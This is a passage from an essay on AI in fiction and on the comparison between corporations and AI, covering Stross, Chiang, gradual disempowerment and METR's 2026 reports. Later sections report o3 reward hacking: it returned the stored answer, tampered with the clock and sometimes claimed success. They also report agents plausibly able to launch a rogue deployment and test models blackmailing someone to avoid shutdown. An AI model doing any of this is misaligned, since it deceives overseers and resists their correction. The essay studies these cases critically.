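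The argument from gifts explains the anger better. A fan who borrows from Harry Potter usually says so and gives the result to other fans. Whoever copied the archive took from those fans without asking and gave back nothing the community wanted. This is a strong complaint about manners and fairness but a weak legal one, since the law has no general rule against accepting a gift and giving nothing back.

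Many writers responded by locking their stories, so people without an account, including newcomers who might have become fans, can no longer read them.

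## Stross and Chiang on the corporation as the dangerous AI

In *Friendship is Optimal*, Hasbro pays for the AI but hardly matters to the plot. In December 2017 two science fiction writers argued that corporations were the AI to worry about. Charles Stross, a British novelist, made the case in Leipzig at the Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly hackers' conference. Ted Chiang, the American author of the story behind the film *Arrival*, made it in an essay for BuzzFeed News. Boing Boing (2017) described them as sharing one view, and Stross told a reader that he had come across Chiang's essay when his own talk was half written. But Stross used the comparison between corporations and AI to forecast what people would do with AI, while Chiang used it to explain why rich technologists were afraid of AI.

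### Stross's slow AI

In the text of his talk *Dude, you broke the future!*, Stross (2018) dated the arrival of artificial intelligence to between 1553 and 1844, because he counted corporations as very old, very slow AIs. In 1844 Britain began to let anyone register a company for a fee. A company can own property, sign contracts and sue. It pursues goals and can outlive everyone who works for it. Stross compared its staff to the replaceable cells of a body. In the spoken version, he added that a company keeps an employee only while that person does the job more efficiently than software. Norbert Wiener had already counted organisations as machines, but Stross described them in the vocabulary of AI safety.

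Stross took Elon Musk's fear of the paperclip maximizer and applied it to Musk's own companies. Tesla maximises batteries, he said, and SpaceX maximises payload in orbit. Their stated goals differ, but every company needs revenue to avoid going bankrupt or being taken over by a bigger one. Stross called this instrumental convergence, the same reasoning Omohundro used to argue that a chess robot would seek electricity. A company usually earns revenue by doing what it claims to do, but sometimes it tries to change the rules so that it gets the money regardless. Stross's main example was the car industry, which paid lobbyists to get laws that suited cars. Together with the oil and road-building industries, he said, it formed a "paperclip maximizing ecosystem" that killed about 1.25 million people a year in road accidents.

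Stross credited regulation with making cars safer. In the 1930s four-wheel brakes were optional, and in the 1950s seat belts were not standard. But he described two ways regulation fails. One is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, often because only people from that industry understand it. His example was Ajit Pai, a former lawyer for the telephone company Verizon, who was then running the American agency that regulates telephone companies.

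The other is regulatory lag, when a law arrives after the technology has moved on. European rules requiring websites to warn visitors about cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise them, took effect in 2011, when companies already had other ways to track people. Stross thought the warnings would have been useful in 1993 or 1996. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, had observed in 1995 that it went through five years' worth of change every year. At that rate, the 18 years from 1993 to 2011 amount to 90 years of change.

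Stross also blamed corporate capture of democratic institutions for Britain's vote to leave the European Union and for Donald Trump's election. He offered little evidence, and many other things could explain both votes. He said he had no solution to the problem of regulation.

### Uber as a maximiser

Stross and Chiang both criticised Uber, so it is a fair test of the analogy. The table compares what safety researchers expect of a paperclip maximizer with what Uber did.

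| Step in the argument | Paperclip maximizer | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Final goal | Paperclips | Transport "as reliable as running water" |
| What any goal requires | Matter and energy | Money |
| Protecting itself | Stops people from switching it off | Campaigned with other firms to exempt itself from a Californian labour law |
| Deceiving overseers | Behaves well while it is weak | Showed inspectors a fake version of its app |
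| Protecting its goal | Refuses any change | Moved into delivering meals |

The labour law would have made many Californian drivers employees, entitled to a minimum wage and sick pay. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on a ballot measure to exempt themselves, and voters passed it. The fake app, part of a program called Greyball, showed nonexistent cars to officials whom Uber suspected of trying to catch its drivers.

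Stross's account needs correcting on the point in the second row. Uber lost money for most of its history and did not report an annual operating profit until 2023, fourteen years after its founding. It survived because investors kept funding it. A company needs cash, and for a while it can raise that cash by persuading investors that profits will come later.

The last row is a bigger difficulty. According to Bostrom and Omohundro, an agent protects its final goal and treats everything else as a means to it. When the pandemic kept people at home in 2020, customers spent more through Uber on deliveries than on rides, and the company readily pursued that revenue. If a company will change its stated goal to protect its income, income is the final goal and the stated one is a means. Stross called revenue an instrumental goal and also the hidden paperclip goal that all companies share. It can't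 be both in the same sense, and Uber's behaviour fits the second description better.

### Speed, copying and staff

The word "slow" in Stross's phrase marks one important difference between a company and a computer program. Uber had been operating for eight years when the European Court of Justice ruled, in the month of Stross's talk, that it was a transport service and not just an app. That is a long time for a taxi driver losing fares, as Stross pointed out, but a court could still respond. Software that could do a year of a company's planning in a day would leave courts and legislators far less time to act.

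AI systems are also easier to copy than corporations. A company that wants a second office has to hire and train people for it, and the new office may work badly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that human expertise takes years to develop and can't be copied directly, whereas anyone with enough computing power can duplicate an AI system. If a program were as ruthless and brilliant as a particular manager, a company could run ten thousand copies of it.

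The most important difference between a company and a paperclip maximizer is that a company depends on people who can object. The public learned about Uber's Greyball program because current and former employees told the *New York Times*. In February 2017 Susan Fowler, an engineer who had left Uber, wrote a blog post about sexual harassment there. The post led to an investigation and dismissals, and that June investors forced out the chief executive, Travis Kalanick. A paperclip maximizer has no staff to leak its plans and no investors who can replace its management. A reader made a similar objection in a MetaFilter discussion, *Dude you broke the future* (2018), arguing that companies respond to customers, rivals and society, whereas the paperclip maximizer's goal has no connection to anything outside it.

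This doesn't make companies safe, since tobacco companies had thousands of employees with consciences and still sold cigarettes for decades. But it does mean that the record of companies understates what a machine with similar goals could do, so the analogy gives people more reason to fear such a machine.

### Chiang's strawberry picker

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang took his example from Musk, who had described an AI built to pick strawberries. As it improves itself, it decides that the best way to get more strawberries is to destroy civilisation and cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang asked why technologists found this story plausible when most people found it absurd, and answered that they already knew organisations that behaved this way. He argued that the strawberry picker does what every technology start-up hopes to do, growing exponentially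 and crushing its competitors until it has a monopoly. He thought billionaires assumed that a superintelligence would stop at nothing because they had taken the same attitude themselves.

Chiang considered a more cynical explanation, that technology companies talk about superintelligence to distract people from what they do with personal data. He rejected it because Mark Zuckerberg, who had the most to gain from such a distraction, was relaxed about AI. Chiang believed the fears of superintelligence were sincere but revealed more about the people who had them than about machines.

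Chiang's other argument concerns insight, the ability to recognise one's own condition or patterns in one's own behaviour, which he regarded as the best test of human-level thought. He found it odd that an AI could be clever enough to outwit humanity but unable to do what most adults have done at some point, which is to step back and ask whether their actions are a good idea. Then he realised that people already lived among machines without insight, in the form of corporations. In his view, the people who run corporations can reflect, but under capitalism they are not rewarded for it and learn to let the market decide what is good.

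Chiang used Facebook as an example of a company whose real goal differed from its stated one. Facebook claimed to connect people with their friends, but Chiang argued that its goal was to show them advertisements. If it wasn't, he asked, why didn't Facebook sell a version without ads? Its owner, Meta, began selling one in Europe in November 2023, but only after courts and regulators had restricted its use of personal data for advertising. This supports both Chiang's suspicion and his view that companies need outside control.

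Chiang's remedy is weaker than his diagnosis. He asked companies to "wake up" and recognise the consequences of what they do, and said that this did not require abandoning capitalism completely. But if capitalism weakens the insight of the people who run companies, as he had just argued, appealing to that insight is unlikely to achieve much. Regulation would fit his argument better, and he complained that the internet had almost none.

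### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger sympathetic to the safety researchers, answered in a 2018 Slate Star Codex post, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that companies and superintelligent machines would both pursue a simple goal at the expense of most of what people value, and that natural selection does the same by favouring whatever reproduces. But he rejected the step from "AI danger resembles capitalism" to "AI danger is not real". Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he wrote, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible.

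Alexander was also suspicious of the claim that billionaires were projecting their own faults onto machines. He thought such explanations were too easy to produce, and made up several for physics. One was that Einstein may have imagined stars that swallow everything around them because he was a superstar who drew money away from the humanities. Alexander also disputed the history, saying that the fear of superintelligence came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and from Yudkowsky, and that Stephen Hawking had endorsed it before Silicon Valley's billionaires did. He compared the argument to judging climate change by the actors who campaign about it or by the bad behavior of many people in Hollywood, neither of which has any bearing on the climate.

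Several of his readers thought he had misread the essay. One, writing as komponisto, said that Chiang's argument was about capitalism and used the billionaires' fear of AI to illustrate it. On this reading, Chiang was saying that capitalism is dangerous in the way the billionaires think AI is, which would be strange if he thought the danger imaginary. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) had also presented the essay as a warning about "predatory capitalism".

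The essay supports both readings. Most of it is about companies, and all its proposals are for companies. But Chiang wrote that the doomsayers' fears did not necessarily reflect a real threat, and that superintelligence was so vague an idea that one could imagine it taking almost any form. Alexander's objection refutes the essay's dismissal of the danger from AI but not its criticism of companies. Another of his readers thought that singling out companies at all took motivated reasoning. Armies and governments also pursue simple goals in ways that harm people, and Stross and Chiang wrote little about governments except as regulators that companies had outmanoeuvred.

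### When the systems stop needing people

Seven years later, Kulveit and colleagues, a group of safety researchers, made a related argument. They apply the word "alignment" to societies as well as machines, and call an economy or a state aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They think today's economies and states are fairly well aligned. They give some credit for this to voting and consumer choice, but more to the less visible fact that economies and states cannot run without human work. In the United States, wages make up about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending about 70 percent of the economy. Most people have money to spend because companies need their labour, and companies serve them to earn that money.

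AI could remove a government's need for its citizens. Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to profits, and the government taxes everything at 30 percent. It collects 18 from wages and 12 from profits. Now suppose AI doubles the country's income to 200, but wages fall to 10. The government collects 60, twice as much as before, but only 3 comes from wages. It has much less reason to care whether its citizens are educated, healthy or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that depend on oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens more easily than states that depend on taxes. Automated police and soldiers would remove another restraint, since human ones can refuse orders.

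Any company or state that keeps people in charge risks falling behind its rivals, which is the trap Butler described in *Erewhon*. Companies that profit from handing control to AI can spend the money on lobbying for more of it, as tobacco companies did to protect cigarettes. People as a whole could lose their influence even if each system did exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems is not enough. They suggest measuring human influence, taxing income from AI and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

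Kulveit and colleagues differ from Stross on the role of people in a company. Stross saw the company as already a dangerous machine with people as its replaceable parts, whereas they think people have kept the machine tolerable. They also cite an earlier paper by Leggett that is closer to Stross's view and describes corporations as machines that enforce "a singleness of purpose".

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises such scenarios for leaving out resistance. In them, every development makes the next one worse, and society slides towards disaster. Jedlička thinks this is unlike history, in which people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and sometimes reverse a trend. The fear that AI is about to take over could itself cause major conflict before any AI does.

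The 2023 strike by film and television writers, which won limits on AI, supports this criticism. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If studios could make films without writers, a strike would cost them nothing, and this is the condition Kulveit and colleagues worry about. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest while people still have something to withhold.

### Stross's four forecasts

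Stross ended his talk with four new uses of AI that he thought would damage society more than the old slow AIs had.

Stross put **targeted propaganda** first. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had used Facebook data to look for voters it could influence, and Stross feared that elections would go to whoever could buy the most trolls. When a reader suggested that the firm was largely a sham, he replied that the real thing would come soon. Britain's Information Commissioner concluded in 2020 that the firm had mostly used ordinary methods and that some of its own staff had doubted their reliability. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated TikTok campaign for the candidate who had come first. Stross was right that organised online propaganda would become a serious threat to elections,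 though most still don't go to whoever buys the most trolls. The British experiments on political persuasion suggest that he overrated the importance of tailoring propaganda to each voter.

Stross's forecast about faked video has held up best. In 2017, making such a video took skill and expensive hardware, but he expected almost anyone to be able to do it in less than a decade. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including a senior executive, were fakes. By the end of 2025, an ordinary user could type a sentence and get a realistic clip with sound.

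Stross also said that by 2027 nobody would be able to believe a video unless it carried a cryptographic signature linking it to the camera. This goes too far, since most videos are still genuine and people often have other evidence. But the industry did develop such signatures, and he was right to doubt that people would use them well. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with an embedded label of this kind to eight social media platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was not real.

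Stross had noticed that people were already using AI to put film stars' faces into pornography. By 2019 an app could produce a fake nude picture from an ordinary photograph of a woman. An EU ban on such "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, the European Commission announced that month. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It is a good example of regulatory lag, because it took effect nine years after Stross's talk, or 45 years of change by the measure he borrowed from Berners-Lee. The amendment that added the ban to the EU's AI Act also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

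The forecast about **addictive generated content** has come partly true. Stross imagined a phone that tracks its owner's eyes and face, works out what excites the owner, and generates ever stronger versions of it. In September 2025 Meta and OpenAI both launched feeds of short AI-generated videos, and companion chatbots already discouraged users from leaving. No company is publicly known to have combined generated content with constant face monitoring. Parents and prosecutors still worried most about ordinary feeds, which select from videos made by people.

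Apps that direct mobs have not appeared in the form Stross described. He imagined a game that trains players to work in teams and then, at a chosen moment, rewards them for attacking people. One reader asked what company would want its users to commit violence, and so far none seems to. But people with a cause have done related things with general-purpose tools. Stross had pictured anti-abortion protesters whose phones told them when a pregnant woman was near a clinic. In 2024 Senator Ron Wyden reported that an anti-abortion group had used commercial location data to send advertisements to people who had visited any of about 600 Planned Parenthood clinics. During the riots in England that August, a list of immigration lawyers' offices and advice centres circulated on Telegram as targets, though counter-protesters turned up in far larger numbers than rioters.

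### Self-directed machines

Stross made a fifth prediction in passing, and it was less successful. He saw little evidence that "human-like, self-directed" AI would arrive any time soon, and thought hardly anyone outside cognitive science departments wanted it. In the talk he joked that an AI with a human mind would sit on the sofa and watch the Super Bowl. He expected "self-optimizing tools" that people could not understand but that resembled a human mind no more than a Boeing 737 resembles a seagull.

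Stross was right that companies had no use for an artificial sports fan. But he treated "human-like" and "self-directed" as one property, and companies turned out to want self-directed AI very much. They now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. In 2026, less than nine years after Stross dismissed the idea, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people's knowledge. METR did not report that this had happened, but a tool that could do it is self-directed in every sense that matters for safety.

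### Models that know they are cheating

Chiang's argument about insight can also be tested now. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's model o3 cheated on programming tasks. In one, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software had already worked out the correct answer to compare with o3's. The model's program found and returned that answer. It also interfered with the clock, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

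METR then asked o3 ten times whether this kind of plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. The program steering the racing boat could not have answered such a question, because it had no concept of a race. Telling o3 in advance not to cheat, or to solve the problem as intended, made almost no difference. When METR presented a task as helping scientists whose research had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

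These figures come from tasks where cheating was common. Across one large set of tasks, o3 cheated in only 0.7 percent of runs. In another set, where it could see the whole scoring program, it cheated in about 30 percent of runs, more than 43 times the rate in the first set. On some tasks o3 also insisted that it had done what the user wanted. METR noted that the model might have treated the tests as a game in which finding loopholes was part of the challenge.

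Chiang could reply that o3's answer does not show insight, because he described a person who stops and reconsiders unprompted, and o3 passed judgement only when asked. METR's comparison with people gives this reply some support. METR had paid human programmers for good scores on the same tasks and knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way, although people also had other ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

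But Chiang's argument needed the stronger claim that a machine intelligent enough to recognise its plan as a bad idea would drop it. o3 could recognise this and carried on. Training had rewarded high scores, and knowing that a method was unwelcome did not remove the reward for using it. The orthogonality thesis allows for this. A strawberry-picking machine could ask whether covering the planet in strawberries was a good idea and conclude that it was, because the plan would produce more strawberries.

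Alexander had used Chiang's own example, Facebook, to describe the same gap. He wrote that Facebook "knows" that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, because its employees know it, but has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Chiang's description of companies therefore fit o3 rather well. But he was wrong to think that more intelligence would correct this fault in a machine, since it had not done so in companies.

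### A faster Anthropic

In his 2021 *New Yorker* article "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", Chiang argued against I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes Chiang's conclusion that the idea becomes "less plausible" the more one examines its assumptions. One of his examples was a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run. A good compiler can translate itself into a faster version, but that version produces the same translations, only sooner, so repeating the process gains nothing. Chiang thought real self-improvement happens in a whole civilisation, where many people build on one another's tools and ideas, rather than inside a single mind.

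The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that since October 2025 the company had probably been improving its models about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, on tasks with clear instructions and answers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate was 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, which would mean that Anthropic would have moved at roughly 1.2 times the old pace without it.

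The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Much real work is also messier than the tasks METR looked at.

Even the central estimate does not show whether Good was right. Suppose a company took twelve months to produce each generation of models, and AI cuts this to six. If AI keeps helping by the same amount, each later generation also takes six months. In an explosion, the time would halve again with each generation, to three months, then six weeks, and the company would get through any number of generations within a year. The two patterns look the same at the start. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year,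 but this is not evidence that acceleration will continue after that.

Chiang's compiler was a poor guide to what happened, because it can only do the same job faster, whereas a model that helps with research can help produce a model that does the research better. He was more accurate about where self-improvement takes place. At Anthropic, the process involves thousands of people, a great deal of money and a large supply of chips. A company with AI in it is improving itself, rather than a program rewriting itself alone, which makes Stross's metaphor of the corporation as an AI nearly literal.

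METR's work also shows how hard it is to monitor such a company from outside. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that put the best estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for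 accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, and it means competition between companies limits what the public can learn about a danger that competition is making worse.

### Asking someone else to slow them down

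Chiang wrote that the people in charge of companies could see the consequences of what they were doing but were not rewarded for acting on it. In 2026 many of them said much the same about themselves. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI research might soon accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing the work.

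Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him, but none of their companies stopped. AP (2026) reported that METR's assessment, which covered the same months, found Anthropic speeding up. Commercial rewards were also growing. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eight times a year in early 2026.

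Like the company in Čapek's play, AI companies have eager customers and shareholders, but they also have competitors. In November Amodei proposed legal requirements that included a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. If only one company waited 90 days while a rival kept up the pace METR measured at Anthropic, the rival would make as much progress in that time as used to take 180 days. If a law required both to wait, neither would fall behind because of it.

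These appeals count against part of Chiang's essay. He thought billionaires saw nothing wrong with ruthless growth as long as they were the ones doing it, but in 2026 several of them asked for limits that would apply to their own companies. His explanation of why insight changes so little has held up better, since Amodei evidently has that insight and Anthropic accelerated anyway.

The employees' letter also shows that a slow AI, unlike a paperclip maximizer, is made up of people who can object to what it does. More than a thousand of its employees signed their names to a warning about it. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of human check to weaken as AI takes over the work, and these employees were building the systems that could replace them.

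According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Stross had used the same term in Leipzig to describe, among other things, an industry getting its regulators to raise barriers against new competitors. Compulsory testing could make powerful models safer and could also be much easier for Anthropic to afford than for a start-up.

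## What stories about AI do to readers and to models

Čapek, Stross and Iceman used stories to describe a danger. In 2017, a group of scholars in Cambridge began asking whether such stories might themselves do harm by giving the public a false picture of AI. Two computer scientists in Atlanta had already proposed that stories could make AI safer by teaching it how people behave. At that time, nobody could test either idea on a model trained on a large share of what people have written about machines. Researchers now can, and some think science fiction helps explain why a model tried to blackmail people in a test.

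### Robots with human bodies

The Cambridge scholars, among them Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. With the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, the centre held four workshops for more than 150 people, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. The Royal Society published the conclusions in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018).

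The participants noticed that stories in English usually give an intelligent machine a human body (and a white one, as Cave and Dihal later argued). Film and television encourage this because they need actors. Writers also tend to imagine machines doing human jobs, and people take themselves as the model of intelligence. Commercial habits limit the number of plots. Studios prefer films that resemble earlier successes, and hurried newspaper editors choose familiar pictures. In Britain, that picture was usually the Terminator, even for articles about AI safety research.

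Japanese fiction more often portrays machines as friends or tools. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a robot cat.

The workshops produced a list of possible harms. People who picture AI as a humanoid robot may overlook biased decisions and lost privacy, which are harder to turn into a good plot. They may think of unemployment only as robots replacing workers one for one, and miss the effects of new kinds of business. Politicians may regulate the wrong thing, either because they believe the stories or because their voters do. Exaggerated hopes can also do harm. In 1954 the head of the American atomic energy agency, Lewis Strauss, promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and critics of nuclear power were still quoting him decades later.

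These are the opinions of well-informed people, and the workshops did not measure any of the effects. Some participants who had worked through the debates over nuclear power offered a counterexample. They thought that public fear had been partly useful, because it pushed engineers to take safety seriously from early on.

People who speak of "false fears" also assume that somebody knows which fears are false. The Royal Society put human-like AI "decades or centuries" away, if it was possible at all, and treated stories about it as a distraction from current problems. Eight years later, METR concluded that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the means and motive to start running without anyone's knowledge. Those agents have no bodies or guns, so the Terminator still misrepresents them. But newspaper readers who took from it only the idea that people might lose control of AI were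 less misled than the workshop participants supposed.

### Four hopes and four fears

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs. People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear that they will stop being human in the process. They hope to be free of work, but fear becoming redundant. They want a machine that meets their every desire, but worry that people will then have no use for one another. They hope AI will give them power over others, but fear that it will turn on them.

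In each pair, the fear grows out of the hope. A machine that can do all of someone's work also makes that person unnecessary to an employer. In *R.U.R.*, Domin promises abundance and Alquist is horrified by that promise, but both are reacting to the same robots. Cave and Dihal thought the difference between the hope and the fear is whether people stay in control.

Cave and Dihal then surveyed the public about the eight ideas with Kate Coughlan of the BBC. *Scary Robots* (2019) reports the responses of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population. Those who had heard of AI rated each idea from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The table shows percentages, counting scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement.

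| Hope | Excited | Concerned | Paired fear | Excited | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living forever | 25 | 21 | Becoming more machine than human | 8 | 38 |
| An easier daily life | 29 | 13 | Machines replacing people | 8 | 51 |
| A perfect friend | 11 | 30 | Preferring AI to people | 8 | 51 |
| Stronger armed forces | 17 | 34 | Computers more powerful than people | 7 | 45 |

Two of the four hopes worried more people than they excited. The wording about the AI friend was entirely positive, saying it would listen whenever needed and meet every desire. But nearly three times as many people disliked the idea as liked it, years before companies sold companion chatbots to millions.

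The survey only partly supports the idea that films had misled people. Of the 622 respondents who described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, and some wrote only "scary" or "creepy". But respondents were slightly more worried about being replaced, or about people preferring machines, than about machines gaining the upper hand. More of them had heard that machines would replace people (55 percent) than that machines would overpower them (44 percent). The question about replacement covered friendships as well as jobs, a slip the researchers acknowledged, so it does not measure fear of unemployment alone. Even so, the answers are closer to the first act of Čapek's play, where robots replace workers, than to *The Terminator*.

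Only 14 people mentioned fiction, and six of those named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. Cave and colleagues said this was too few to draw conclusions from. People can absorb an idea from a film without naming it, but a survey taken once can't show whether films made people afraid or whether people who were already uneasy found the films convincing. Better-off respondents were more likely to have heard that machines might overpower people, which surprised the researchers because they associated that idea with the tabloids.

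Many respondents already thought about AI much as Zuboff or Stross did. About 62 percent felt unable to influence how AI developed. One wrote, "Who is going to ask me?", and another expected companies to go ahead whatever individuals thought.

The public still feared AI after language models became popular, although using the real thing ought to have reduced the fear if it came mainly from films. The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a survey from that period, found that a third of the public used a chatbot at least monthly and that people felt they understood AI better. But a growing share expected it to do more harm than good, and "scary" was still one of their common words for it. The sense of exclusion has lasted as well. In *UK Compass*, a 2026 report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, a former teacher in Lancashire says of AI, "It's for those people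 up there, it's not for us."

### A robot that learns to pay for medicine

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, suggested in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) that a machine could learn a culture's unspoken values from its stories. They thought this could help with the specification problem, which is that nobody can write down every rule a machine should follow, because most social rules are too obvious for people to state.

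They called their system Quixote, after the hero of Cervantes's novel, who reads about knights and sets out to live like one. (He also attacks windmills because of what he has read, so the name suits the risks of the method too.)

Their example is a robot that has to fetch a prescription drug. If it gets a reward only for bringing the drug home, and loses a little for each move, the best plan is to steal it, since robbery takes the fewest steps. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, described how to make honesty pay better:

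1. Ask many people to write a simple story about the same errand. One might begin with John walking to the bank and waiting in line.
2. Combine the stories into a "plot graph", which records the events, which of them must come before others, and which never occur in the same story. Someone who leaves out a step or puts one in the wrong place then does little damage, because the other stories correct it.
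3. List every story that the graph allows, as a tree whose branches are the points where the plot could go different ways.
4. Reward the robot each time it moves to the next event in one of these stories. Events that occur in more of the stories earn more. Any other move costs a point.
5. Let the robot practise by trial and error until it finds the behaviour that earns the most.

Suppose each story event earns 8 points on average and every other move loses 1 point. An honest trip takes 30 moves, and eight of them are story events, such as seeing a doctor, withdrawing money and buying the drug. It earns 8 × 8 − 22 = 42 points. A robbery takes only 12 moves, and only two of them, leaving the house and going to the pharmacy, belong to any story. It earns 2 × 8 − 10 = 6 points.

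Unlike the racing boat, the robot can't earn points by going round in circles. Its position in the tree records what has already happened, so going back to the bank a second time earns nothing.

In the published test, a simulated robot practised the errand 200,000 times. The robot could see a doctor in two places, and each visit had a one in four chance of ending without a prescription. Both visits would fail on one trip in 16. When that happened, the robot had learned to buy a weaker drug that needed no prescription, although it could have stolen the stronger one.

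The result is modest, because Harrison and Riedl drew the plot graph for this test by hand, matched its events to the robot's actions themselves, and chose the size of the rewards to suit this one small world. The robot learned which sequence of actions earned the most points, not that theft is wrong, and it would have learned to rob the pharmacy just as easily from a graph made from crime stories. In a 2016 Georgia Tech press release, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl called the technique a primitive first step towards moral reasoning.

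Riedl's larger ambition was for machines to read novels, fables and television scripts. In *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, Riedl (2016) admitted that this would be hard, partly because stories leave out what their readers already know. A news report of a bank robbery describes what was unusual about it, so a machine that read only such reports would have a strange idea of what happens in banks. But stories have an advantage over watching people, because an author can state what a character is thinking.

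In Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), the radio programme's host, Ira Flatow, asked Riedl whether a machine that learned from television would conclude that life was all shooting. Riedl answered that villains usually get what they deserve and that antiheroes are a small minority. He said that, given enough stories, the most common values would "bubble up to the top". He opposed choosing suitable stories for the machine because whoever chose them might accidentally reinforce the wrong behaviour.

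A smaller project later did choose its stories. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) collects a long-running comic strip from the American children's magazine *Highlights*, in which Goofus behaves badly and Gallant behaves well. *Highlights* gave permission, whereas most authors whose books were used to train language models were never asked.

Riedl's argument relies on the assumption that the machine will identify with the hero. According to Georgia Tech, Quixote earned rewards for acting like the protagonist. The assumption is safe when a programmer decides which character's actions earn points and the story is about John going to the bank. But a language model is trained on stories with every kind of character. If a developer then tells the model that it is an AI, it most resembles the AI characters, who are the villains in many famous stories.

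### Blackmail in an invented office

In 2025 Anthropic reported tests that made this more than a theoretical worry. Its researchers gave AI models a job in an invented workplace, with access to email. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that a fictional person planned to shut it down and had a secret. Without being asked to, models from several developers, including Anthropic's own Claude, sometimes threatened to reveal the secret unless the person called off the shutdown.

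Omohundro had predicted something like this in his argument about the chess robot, but a thriller writer would have predicted it too. A machine that discovers a guilty secret and a plan to disconnect it is in a typical thriller plot, and readers know what usually comes next. So the same behaviour could come from reasoning about goals or from continuing a familiar story.

The best-known version of the second explanation is "the void", a June 2025 essay by nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who has published web novels and done research on language models. After pretraining, nostalgebraist explained, a model can continue almost any text and has no particular character. To turn it into an assistant, developers showed it conversations between a person and a helpful AI and had it write the AI's side. When Anthropic's researchers wrote sample conversations like these in 2021, no such assistant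 existed, so the model had to play a science fiction character it had very little information about.

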